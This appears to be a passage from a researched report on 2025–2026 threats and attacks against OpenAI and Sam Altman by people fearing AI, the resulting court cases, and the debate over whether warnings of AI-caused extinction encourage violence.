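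In a public statement, Stop AI named the man as Sam Kirchner, one of its founders. It said that earlier in the week he had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. It also said that he had behaved erratically and renounced non-violence, and that the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it on people who worked at AI companies. The group said it had kept him away from the money, expelled him and told the police.

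According to the group, members met Kirchner later on the day of the assault. They said he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge the assault publicly. They were still in touch with him on Thursday evening and did not think he had a weapon or posed an immediate threat. On Friday morning they found his home unlocked and no sign of him. They then warned the security departments of the major American AI companies. Hours before the lockdown, the man police had named posted on social media that he was no longer part of Stop AI.

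Stop AI's members knew Kirchner and had no obvious reason to invent an assault by one of their own founders, so their account of it is fairly credible, though it is only one side. The evidence that he threatened OpenAI is weaker. The group said it was "unaware of any specific threat", and it described what the victim feared without quoting Kirchner. OpenAI went further in its message to staff, saying he had "expressed interest" in hurting people, which implies that he had said something about it. The company may have had its own information, or it may have been repeating Stop AI's warning in stronger words. The emergency call may also have come from that warning. If so, all three accounts would depend on one frightened activist and would not confirm one another.

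The lockdown was still reasonable. When a man's former colleagues tell a company that he has renounced non-violence and disappeared, the company has to act before it can find out exactly what he said.

Stop AI did not know where Kirchner was when it published its statement, and it worried that he might harm himself as well as others. The only violence anyone alleged was against a fellow activist. Neither Stop AI nor WIRED reported that he had attacked anyone at OpenAI, or that police had arrested or charged him.

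### How the protest groups responded

Stop AI said that it was committed to non-violence and wished no harm on anyone, including the people developing superintelligence. Some of the protests at OpenAI had been illegal or disruptive. In February 2025 police arrested protesters who had locked the front doors of one of its offices. In November a man jumped onstage during an interview with Altman to serve him a subpoena, and Stop AI said the man was its public defender. Neither action was a threat of violence.

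PauseAI US, which Elmore runs, condemned the reported threat and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. It said that Kirchner and another activist had founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. PauseAI US requires volunteers to sign an agreement to obey the law and remain non-violent. Organisers check the signs at its protests and reject any that might seem to suggest violence, including pictures of blood. The group acknowledged one joint protest with Kirchner outside OpenAI in February 2024, before Stop AI existed.

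One EA Forum user thought Stop AI had not broken with Kirchner clearly enough. Stop AI ended its statement by telling him that the group cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from", followed by a slogan about never pausing and winning. The user considered the slogan badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people were anxious that Kirchner might hurt them, and said that Kirchner's time working on AI issues had to be over. The user gave no source for the figure of hundreds.

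Another user replied that the group presumably meant Kirchner had not hurt anyone yet, which is hard to reconcile with the group's own report of an assault. A better defence of the message is that people who fear a missing friend may do something terrible have good reason to tell him it isn't too late, though the slogan did nothing to help with that.

### The attack on Altman's home

The fullest public account of the April attack is a sworn statement by FBI agent Alexis Villalobos in *Criminal Complaint* (2026). Villalobos included only the facts needed to show a judge that there were grounds for an arrest. The complaint does not name Altman or OpenAI, but San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins has publicly identified Altman as the intended victim.

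According to Villalobos, in the early hours of 10 April 2026 security cameras filmed Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, throwing a lit firebomb at two neighbouring houses that Altman owned. The firebomb set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Moreno-Gama fled and reached OpenAI's headquarters just under 90 minutes later, where he tried to break the glass doors. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found more incendiary devices.

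Nobody was hurt at either place. Security staff at the house put out the fire, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). By early May, officials had not said whether Altman was at home at the time.

Police also found that Moreno-Gama was carrying a three-part document. Villalobos reports that in the first part, Moreno-Gama wrote that he had "killed/attempted to kill" Altman and was advocating that others kill too. It also listed names and addresses that appeared to belong to board members and chief executives of AI companies, and to investors. The second part was about the danger of human extinction from AI, and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama seems to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas on the same day.

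*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, says that Moreno-Gama "admitted" in the document to attempting to kill the chief executive. But the writer probably did not yet know the outcome, because the document says "killed/attempted to kill" and includes a letter to the chief executive in case he lived. If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, it is strong evidence of what he meant to do, but not a confession made after the event.

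### The charges

State and federal prosecutors both charged Moreno-Gama. The most serious charges are two state counts of attempted murder. Jenkins said he had tried to kill Altman and a security guard at the house. The SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists further charges, including arson of the gate, igniting a destructive device with intent to murder and, at the headquarters, attempted criminal threats and attempted arson of an occupied building. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison.

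The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten years. SFist and other outlets described the second charge as possession of an unregistered gun. They probably misunderstood it, because "firearm" in the federal law that Villalobos cites includes incendiary devices, and the sworn statement does not mention a gun. But the SF District Attorney separately alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas with a gun, a knife and ammunition. The two offices may have chosen to disclose different things, since Villalobos left out whatever the arrest warrant did not require.

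Reports also differ on whether officials called the attack terrorism. In the press release, U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian says his office will treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows that Moreno-Gama was trying to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press story, as it appeared in Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), quotes this promise without the condition. Neither of the two federal charges is a terrorism charge.

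### Moreno-Gama's links to AI-risk groups

Moreno-Gama had taken part in online discussions of AI risk, but PauseAI said he had no role in the group. He joined its Discord forum about two years before the attack and posted roughly 34 messages there. PauseAI said that none of them explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". After the attack, Discord banned him for what it called "off-platform behavior".

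He also wrote essays and posts on other sites. The newsletter article *Why the AI backlash has turned violent* describes him as a reader of Yudkowsky and quotes the San Francisco Chronicle, which found that he had published several warnings that AI could cause human extinction. He accused Altman and other technology leaders of lacking morals and gambling with humanity's future. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

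The Chronicle reported that his writing became more urgent over time and that some of it came close to calling for extreme action, even though moderators had warned against violence. It is unclear from the quoted passage which community they moderated, or whether they were warning him specifically or everyone there. PauseAI's statement covers only the messages on its own forum, so it does not contradict the Chronicle's description of his writing as a whole.

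Moreno-Gama's links to organised groups were much weaker than those of Kirchner, who had founded a protest group and had worked with the people who raised the alarm. Moreno-Gama had posted in a forum, and nobody has reported that PauseAI knew of a plan. PauseAI condemned the attack, and so did the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. People were soon arguing over whether warnings of extinction had driven Moreno-Gama to it. In a blog post, Altman suggested that a critical profile in The New Yorker that week might have contributed. He also shared a picture of his husband and young son, hoping to evoke empathy, and wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

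### The case in court

Moreno-Gama first appeared in state court on 14 April, when a judge ordered him held without bail. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called him a kind, hard-working person who had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI. WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), another Associated Press report, quotes her as blaming "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm". She said prosecutors had charged him excessively to please Altman. His parents said that he had never harmed anyone and that his mental health problems had begun recently.

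Jenkins called it a targeted attack, and an FBI official said it was planned. A mentally ill person can still plan an attack, so the two sides may agree about much of what happened. They disagree about what Moreno-Gama intended, and attempted murder requires an intent to kill. The document is likely to be important because it is the most direct evidence of his intent, and the defence will have to explain it.

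In June, San Francisco police were considering whether the suspect had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a Chronicle report that officers were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and the woman may have known nothing about any attack.

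On 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment and can avoid a conviction. Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion for the time being. She said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, a severe loss of contact with reality, and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that, after Moreno-Gama asked for more time, the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the prosecution has enough evidence for a trial.

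### The gunfire at Altman's home and other incidents

Somebody also shot at Altman's home within days of the firebombing, according to both the article that alyaza reposted and Barr (2026), *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*. According to the reposted article, police arrested two people in their twenties for allegedly firing from a car and driving away, and little was known about their motives. Police made these arrests less than two days after arresting Moreno-Gama.

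The shooting should not count as an attack on AI without evidence of its motive. Moreno-Gama was already under arrest when it happened, and in a statement sworn on 13 April, Villalobos did not mention the shooting or accuse anyone else of helping him. A rich and famous man's house can attract gunfire for other reasons, though the target and timing make a connection easy to imagine. Someone who reads only that Altman's home was attacked twice in one weekend could easily conclude that both attacks came from people afraid of AI.

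The same article describes a shooting in Indianapolis earlier that week. An unknown attacker fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had just voted to approve a data centre, and left a sign reading "NO DATA CENTERS". The sign makes it fairly clear that the grievance was about a local building project. Gibson did no AI research, and nothing in the account links the attacker to the AI safety community.

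On 10 August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's office in Washington for about two hours before police removed them. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the occupation as a protest against AI. Staying in an office without permission is closer to blocking a doorway than to arson, although the word "storming" makes it sound like an assault.

### The people at risk

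The authorities have not said that anyone in these cases singled out an individual researcher. In November the alleged danger was to OpenAI's employees in general. In April the main target was Altman, who runs the company, and Villalobos describes the list in the document as consisting of executives, board members and investors. In the 2017 report, by contrast, a programmer claimed to have received personal threats over their own project.

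Researchers at OpenAI still had reason to be afraid. If the security staff's account is right, Moreno-Gama said he wanted to kill anyone inside the headquarters, and he could not have told capabilities researchers from safety researchers or other staff. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) quotes Jenkins as calling the attack an "extreme danger" to those around Altman and "those who work for his company". However, the attempted murder charges concern only the attack on the house.

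Guards probably came closest to harm in April. One is an alleged victim of attempted murder, and others confronted Moreno-Gama at the headquarters before the police arrived. Someone who attacks an AI company because of its research is likely to first meet its security staff, who have no say in what it builds.

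## The dispute over whether warnings of extinction lead to violence

On 12 April 2026, two days after the attack on Altman's home, Sriram Krishnan wrote on X that "the doomers" should take a serious look at "what they have helped incite". Krishnan is a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, and "doomers" is an unfriendly name for people who expect AI to kill everyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that other supporters of the industry also blamed its critics for creating a climate of fear. Prominent people in the AI safety community condemned the attack but rejected the blame.

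### The argument that warnings are to blame

The accusation has two premises and a conclusion.

1. If someone believes that a few people are about to kill everyone, violence against those people will seem justified.
2. The AI safety community spreads that belief.
3. So the community bears some responsibility when somebody attacks the people who build AI.

João Camargo, an X user quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, wrote that if AI leaders and researchers are likely to cause human extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified", and that nobody can coherently believe the first claim and deny the second. According to Wright's *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026), Krishnan called the attack "the logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*,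 called it the "predictable endpoint of an ideology". He also described Moreno-Gama as a PauseAI member, which the group denies.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt is an independent researcher who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism. In an interview for Goldman (2026), *Pause AI and Stop AI*, she said that Elmore had never advocated violence. But she thought constant talk of imminent extinction could radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody told them to hurt anyone.

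Camargo and Krishnan argued that violence follows logically from the belief. Weiss-Blatt argued that the belief will drive some people to violence, whether or not it gives them a good reason. A sound argument against violence would refute Camargo and Krishnan, but Weiss-Blatt could still be right, because a frightened person may never hear or accept that argument.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that some of the conversation about AI was irresponsible and that such ideas "do have consequences". Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, reports that Lehane objected to two extremes, the doomers with their dark view of humanity and the people who promise that everyone will soon be painting watercolours in a beachside home. Angelo also connects the backlash to predictions of mass unemployment, several of which came from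 the heads of AI companies.

### What Altman said

In his blog post after the attack, quoted at length in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, Altman wrote that "words have power too". He said he had brushed aside someone's warning that the New Yorker profile made things more dangerous for him at a time of great anxiety about AI. Now, awake and angry in the middle of the night, he thought he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

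Altman was therefore complaining about an article on his own honesty, and did not blame warnings of extinction. He soon said he regretted some of his wording, after an editor at an AI newsletter pointed out that he had implied a piece of journalism was responsible for the attack, according to Wong in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home*. The article is also unlikely to have caused the attack, because Moreno-Gama had told a reporter months before it appeared that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", as Mills (2026) recounts in *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman*. He was referring to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

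Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* complicates the claim that the safety community alone is to blame by noting that Altman himself wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A year earlier, Musk had compared building AI to summoning a demon. If spreading this belief makes someone responsible, Altman shares responsibility for the attack on his own home.

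A critic could reply that only Yudkowsky's warning gives an angry reader somebody to attack, because he says that whoever builds a superintelligence will kill everyone, whereas Altman presents himself as trying to make AI safe. The distinction is fair, but it narrows the accusation from warnings in general to warnings that blame particular people.

Mowshowitz, who thinks AI may well kill everyone, accepted much of the narrower complaint. He asked people to stop calling AI developers evil or murderers, and to stop saying the companies had brought violence on themselves, even if they believed it was true. He saw nothing wrong with saying that if anyone builds it, everyone dies, because that is a claim about cause and effect. Calling everyone who tries to build it a mass murderer is a moral accusation, though a desperate reader may not distinguish between the two.

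### Whether violence could stop AI

Yudkowsky replied to the critics in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argued mainly that violence would not prevent the catastrophe. A superintelligence built in any country could kill people everywhere, so stopping one person or company would achieve nothing. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it no longer needed. If the researcher about to make the next discovery died in an accident, someone else would make a different one a few months later.

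He added that stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compared an attacker to a parent who kills puppies because their child has cancer, and said that killing puppies does not cure cancer, however sure the parent is of the diagnosis.

One commenter thought this comparison would not persuade anybody tempted to attack, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while Altman has some influence on AI. The commenter suggested a closer parallel, in which someone who wants to end cancer starts killing smokers.

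A more serious difficulty is that many people in the safety community value delay. lc's whole strategy in 2022 was to gain time, and another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that closing Google's AI laboratory might gain months in which to pass laws or make progress on alignment. Anyone who values delay cannot dismiss an attack just because it would only gain time. They have to argue that it would gain no time, or that the political damage would lose more time than the attack gained.

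Yudkowsky argued that violence damages the cause. He cited statistics showing that non-violent movements succeed more often, especially where the police function properly. The best-known research on this question, by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, so it may not apply to a campaign for an AI treaty. A commenter who had reviewed studies of protest was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. The commenter had found no good evidence on movements with both violent and peaceful protesters.

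Another reader doubted even this, arguing that researchers may be reluctant to publish a finding that violence works, and that violent groups that win can later hide or excuse what they did. The reader cited the Weathermen, American radicals who bombed government buildings in the 1970s. Some of them later held desirable university posts. Someone replied that the success of individual members does not show that the group achieved its aims.

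The aftermath of the April attack fits Yudkowsky's prediction, although it is only one case. When Elmore landed in Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, reporters wanted to ask her about the firebombing. She told Goldman that people were smearing her group by connecting it with the attack. People on X demanded that others stop promoting the idea that AI could end humanity.

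### Private attacks and state force

In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a data centre by airstrike if it broke an international ban. Critics have often cited this as a call for violence. One X user argued that a person who would attack another country to stop AI can object to smaller attacks only on the grounds that they are less effective.

Yudkowsky answered that lawful force is different. In a well-run country, force comes from only a few known sources, and people can avoid it by learning and following the rules. Someone who pays their taxes can be confident that nobody will shoot them over taxes. He wanted the same for AI. Under his proposed treaty, governments would gather specialised AI chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. They would warn everyone in advance, and would bomb an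 illegal data centre, with conventional weapons, only if diplomacy had failed. He wanted Altman to live under that law like everybody else and to have no other reason to fear violence.

Predictability does not fully explain the difference, because a private attacker can announce a rule too. Thubron reports in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* that the first part of the document police found on Moreno-Gama was titled "Your Last Warning". An executive who gave up AI might have been safe from him. But if anyone willing to use violence could make rules for other people, the rules would conflict and nobody could obey them all. Yudkowsky's short list of sources addresses that problem. A private attacker also gives the accused no hearing or right of appeal, which courts provide.

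Some readers thought he trusted states too much. A Russian commenter wrote that Russia's laws are so broad that everybody breaks some of them, which lets the authorities punish anyone they like. This is a good reason to worry about how some governments would enforce a treaty, but it doesn't make a private attack more legitimate, and a person can consistently want the treaty and condemn the firebombing.

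Yudkowsky's distinction helps less with what people should do if governments never agree to a treaty. One commenter expected people without lawful recourse to act in self-defence, and added that nobody should hope for sane people to refrain from "acting against" those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. It isn't clear what action the commenter meant, but the comment had just discussed Parliament's use of force against Charles I. This opinion was unusual in that discussion, and Yudkowsky had argued against it in the essay being discussed.

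### Whether futility is a moral objection

Critics replied that anyone who opposes violence only because it would fail would support it if it could succeed. Mowshowitz called this perhaps the worst argument of all. He thought people discussed whether violence would work because the answer was not obvious, while nearly everyone already agreed that violence was immoral. He also made the statement the critics were asking for, writing that political violence "would be immoral even if it were effective".

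The critics are wrong to infer that someone who argues that violence will not work would approve of it if it did. A shopkeeper who tells a teenager that the shop has cameras is not approving of theft in shops without them. But arguing only from consequences has a weakness, because a listener who decides that this case is an exception is left with no reason to hold back. The pleas against violence in the 2017 LessWrong thread had the same weakness.

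Rejecting violence on principle answers the critics because it does not depend on whether anyone expects violence to succeed. But Mowshowitz's principle allows no exceptions, which makes it hard to defend. Readers objected that many states began in violence and that people have had good reason to rebel against corrupt ones. It would be enough for him to say that private citizens in a working democracy may not attack people because of the harm they expect those people's work to cause.

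The futility of an attack also matters more morally than the critics allowed. Most people accept using force to stop a killer only if the danger is immediate, nothing milder would work, and the force has a real prospect of success. An attack that would save nobody fails the last condition, so it isn't defence. Camargo left this out when he claimed that the belief in extinction justifies assassination. In a hypothetical case that meets every condition, such as a man about to press a button that destroys the world, most people would allow force, including most critics of the safety community.

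When X users pressed Yudkowsky on this, he linked to his old essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". In it, he defends the kind of firm rule that a commenter had recommended in the 2017 thread, arguing that people easily convince themselves that a harmful act serves the greater good. This argument is closer to a principle than the one about puppies, though it still rests on a claim about human error.

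One LessWrong commenter was not satisfied and tried to explain why these discussions frighten outsiders. In the commenter's view, most people expect to hear simply that terrorism is wrong. When someone instead argues at length that terrorism would not work, listeners cannot tell what that person's next long argument will recommend. The commenter still hoped somebody would explain, in terms that people unfamiliar with philosophy could follow, why ordinary morality applies even when the world is in danger.

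### An earlier warning about vulnerable readers

Before anyone attacked OpenAI, members of the community had worried that warnings of extinction could lead to violence. *Death and Desperation*, a LessWrong post from some time between April 2022 and May 2024, warned that Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" was making some vulnerable people feel desperate. The writer observed that the community encouraged its members to "do something", which usually meant taking up safety research but could sound like a war cry to people who thought their families were in danger. The writer was most concerned about lonely, anxious or depressed people who had little to lose and dreamed of saving humanity.

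The post's writer anticipated a problem with the argument that violence would be futile. He or she conceded that bombing an OpenAI data centre would probably fail, but thought it might look like the only hope to somebody who had run out of options. A person who has heard that humanity has almost no chance may try something that is very unlikely to work.

The post had a score of minus three from five votes when one reader upvoted it for raising an important point. Five votes are too few to show that the community rejected the warning, but the replies offered only vague remedies, such as more support for people who were struggling.

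After the April attack, Agustín Covarrubias raised the same concern. He helps run Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes him as saying that it was wrong to blame the safety community, but that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action. He thought preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, saw peaceful protest as part of that effort because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

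### What the two OpenAI cases can show

To connect a warning with an attack, an investigator would want to know what the attacker had read, whether his behaviour changed afterwards, and what reasons he gave. It is much harder to find out whether he would have attacked someone anyway. Researchers would have to compare many people who had heard the warnings with similar people who had not, and attacks are too rare for that.

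The evidence about Moreno-Gama's stated reasons is strong. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home was likely a Pause AI follower* (2026) reports that he published six long posts between January and March. In one, "A Eulogy for Man", he wrote that "a few insecure men at the top" had chosen to build AI, and praised a figure called the Warrior, who is willing to kill for his ideas. Part of the document police found on him was about "our impending extinction". If he wrote all this and carried out the attack, he probably chose his target because he feared extinction.

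Other influences may have mattered as much. The remark about "Luigi-ing" suggests that he admired a killing unrelated to AI. His lawyer says he had acute psychosis at the time. If so, illness may explain why he acted when so many people with the same fears did not. However, people with psychosis can also build delusions out of ideas they have heard from others. Mowshowitz pointed out that it is unclear whether PauseAI's language affected him or he joined its forum because he was already afraid.

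In December 2025 he wrote on PauseAI's forum that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. Stop AI said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after receiving a firm yes. It is therefore hard to argue that either protest group encouraged him to attack anyone. This does not refute Weiss-Blatt's claim, which was about how frightening messages affect people even when nobody calls for violence.

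Kirchner's case shows less. According to Goldman, callers told police in November 2025 that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". This account is more specific than Stop AI's public statement, but it is second-hand, and Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026. If the reports are true, even a founder of a group committed to non-violence can abandon that commitment, but they do not establish whether he did so because of his fear of AI, his quarrel with the group or something else.

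Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* compares the recent attackers with the Unabomber, who justified nearly 20 years of bombings as necessary to save humanity from technology. His case shows that an apocalyptic belief can lead someone to kill, but it is weak evidence about the effect of other people's warnings, because he wrote his own manifesto.

Millions of people have heard that AI might cause human extinction, and very few have attacked anyone over it. The risk that any one listener will become violent must be tiny, but a large enough audience can still include an attacker. Some critics call such warnings "stochastic terrorism", meaning that they make an attack by someone more likely without calling for one. An X user called Tenobrus objected that the accusation is unfalsifiable and that all political sides use it to link their opponents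 to unrelated crimes.

People also threaten violence over AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. After the firebombing, Angelo found comments on Instagram and TikTok that cheered the attacker. The political scientist Robert Pape found that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials and corporations in support of their beliefs. Hostility from these other sources makes it difficult to isolate the effect of one community's warnings.

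### Influence and responsibility

Even if the warnings influenced Moreno-Gama, that alone would not make the people who gave them responsible for his actions. Wright argued that a speaker is not morally responsible for a listener's act that the speaker neither supported nor meant to encourage. He still thought it useful to ask which kinds of speech make violence more likely, so that conscientious people can choose their words better.

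A reader of Mowshowitz's post disagreed, pointing out that drunk drivers go to prison for deaths they did not intend but could have foreseen. However, warning of a real danger may save lives, and drunk driving has no comparable benefit. Whether a warning is reckless depends largely on how likely the danger is and how carefully the speaker describes it. Someone who puts the risk of extinction near zero will see only the harm the warnings might do, so this dispute is partly a repeat of the two sides' older disagreement about the risks of AI.

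Wright also thought that an honest list of influences would include the industry's political spending. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $50 million to a campaign group that opposes AI regulation. Wright argued that when people believe the rich have blocked every lawful way of controlling AI, a few of them may become more willing to break the law. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, made a similar point about the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. In Moreno-Gama's case, the evidence for these causal claims is no better than the evidence for the claim about Yudkowsky.

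### Threats against AI's critics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, reported that an investor had called for violence against him. The report is first-hand, but in the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Marcus does not name the investor or repeat the words. Readers cannot tell whether the call was serious, and it may not have been a threat in the strict sense.

Mowshowitz also wrote that some people who want faster AI have threatened its opponents or called for violence against them. He said they reason that AI will cure diseases, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. The argument against the safety community applies to this reasoning too. If a few campaigners are about to condemn millions of sick people to death, violence against the campaigners could also seem justified. Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that delay leads to deaths, but it would be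 unfair to hold him responsible for a threat against Marcus. Critics who blame Yudkowsky for the firebombing need to explain why he should be treated differently.

Other people taunted campaigners for being peaceful. One X user asked Elmore why she didn't bomb a data centre if stopping AI was so important. Yudkowsky collected several such posts and told young readers not to fall for them, arguing that people who want faster AI would be afraid to provoke violence if they thought it would work. He may have read too much into the posts, since many of the posters were probably mocking what they saw as hypocrisy. A commenter pointed out that one post was a joke making the same point as Yudkowsky. An unstable reader could still act on a dare that was not meant seriously.

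## The 2026 debate over treating AI developers as enemies

A month before the firebombing, LessWrong users were debating whether people who fear AI should regard its developers as enemies. Gabriel Alfour, who has also written about how governments could prevent superintelligence, argued that nice, clever people keep losing political fights because they refuse to see that they have enemies. His post was on LessWrong by the end of January 2026 and may date from 2025. Critch, who had asked people in 2023 to stop vilifying OpenAI, argued in a post on 9 March 2026 that telling people they have enemies makes a catastrophe more likely.

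### Alfour on Greenpeace

In *How to think about enemies*, Alfour chose Greenpeace as his example because he considered it a fairly tame enemy. He was writing for people who hope to limit climate change with nuclear power, carbon capture or emissions trading. In 2019 Greenpeace USA and more than 600 other organisations told the US Congress that they would "vigorously oppose" laws promoting any of these. Alfour concluded that Greenpeace was these readers' enemy, even if they had not noticed, and that it was winning because they were not fighting back.

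Alfour defined enemies as two sides with lasting, contradictory interests, neither of which expects a reconciliation or a lasting compromise soon, so that each will predictably work against the other. He did not mean that Greenpeace was evil or stupid. He thought enemies could still follow rules, and he ruled out gratuitous insults and destroying Greenpeace's property. He also expected enemies to negotiate, and sometimes to join forces against a greater danger, once each had enough power to make the other listen.

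The post barely mentions AI, but Alfour applied it to AI in the comments, where he blamed LessWrong's culture for the community's support of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A reader objected that although people associated with the community had founded such companies, most LessWrong users probably thought this was a disaster. Alfour replied that he was describing what people had done, regardless of how they felt about it. Yudkowsky had introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, and members of the community had founded Anthropic.

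The two also disagreed about an old LessWrong discussion of OpenAI, from about two years before ChatGPT. The most popular answer there recommended that people who took safety seriously consider working at the company. In the second most popular, Ben Pace was happy that OpenAI supported researchers such as Christiano. Alfour thought this was the kind of help one should not give an enemy. He argued that anyone who had seen OpenAI as an enemy would have expected it to use all its research, including what it called safety research, to improve capabilities. But Pace had also written that OpenAI seemed to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible, and that this was an obvious reason to think its effect might be harmful overall. He had noticed the danger without thinking of the company as an enemy, though Alfour could fairly answer that noticing it had changed very little.

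Their argument about norms was more practical. The reader thought that anyone who makes people think worse of a real organisation should cite sources as a journalist would. Alfour had cited only the letter to Congress, which was mainly about fossil fuels and which Greenpeace might have signed as a compromise. Alfour called this a selective demand for rigour, which would lead a community to think too well of everyone. The reader answered that higher standards make criticism better, not milder. Alfour has a point, since people seldom ask for the evidence behind a compliment. However, the claim that Open Philanthropy had funded Mechanize failed as soon as somebody questioned it, which is a good argument for the reader's standard.

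*A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* attributes the reluctance to stigmatize them more to friendship than to norms. It says many rationalists and effective altruists still see AI company staff as members of their own tribe, and often know them as housemates or old friends. It calls for people to "vilify" leaders, developers and investors, and counts even the companies' safety staff among those who "are not the good guys". This goes from calling people enemies to calling them bad, a step Alfour had carefully avoided.

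Hostility may be hard to avoid in practice. One reader suggested that Alfour say "opponent" or "adversary", because "enemy" implies a wish to do harm. Alfour replied that a chess game soon ends, whereas AI companies would remain enemies until they built superintelligence or something durably prevented them. He recommended staying cordial and professional with enemies, but admitted that this is difficult when each side is trying to undermine the other. In his post, he had dismissed the worry about becoming too aggressive, which is Critch's subject, as "meekness".

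### Critch on promoting enmity

In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, Critch distinguished enmity from conflict. People in a conflict may be working hard to find a solution that suits both sides, while enemies generally are not. He argued that groups are more likely to try to destroy each other when they expect they will have to do so to get what they want. Declaring two groups enemies, even sincerely, strengthens that expectation and may help make the declaration true. Critch believed such talk was already increasing the risk of extinction, but in the post he tried only to describe how it could do so.

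Critch and Alfour disagree partly about what "enemy" means. Enemies in Alfour's sense negotiate, so Critch might say that many of them are merely in conflict. Their more serious disagreement is about the effect of using the word in public. Alfour expected it to rouse people who were losing and eventually get their opponents to negotiate, while Critch expected it to make both sides stop looking for a deal.

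Critch illustrated the idea with a person called Alice, who talks about two groups in a tense and dangerous relationship.

| How far Alice promotes enmity | Who hears her | What she says |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | An outsider who asks her privately whether the groups' leaders hate each other | She isn't sure, or would rather leave the question to the leaders |
| Minimally | One colleague with no connection to either group | She thinks the leaders basically hate each other |
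| Weakly | A few colleagues with connections to the groups | She thinks the leaders basically hate each other |
| Moderately | A meeting that includes both groups | The groups obviously want to destroy each other |
| Strongly | Everyone who reads a high-profile social media post | She tells one leader that the other hates them and wants to destroy them |

The scale shows that an honest person can still choose where and how often to say something. But Alice's claim also becomes more extreme as her audience grows, from hatred to a desire to destroy, so the scale does not separate the harm of publicity from the harm of exaggeration. Alice is also an outsider describing other people's quarrel, whereas most of the comments under the post were about people who take part in the quarrel by calling AI developers their own enemies.

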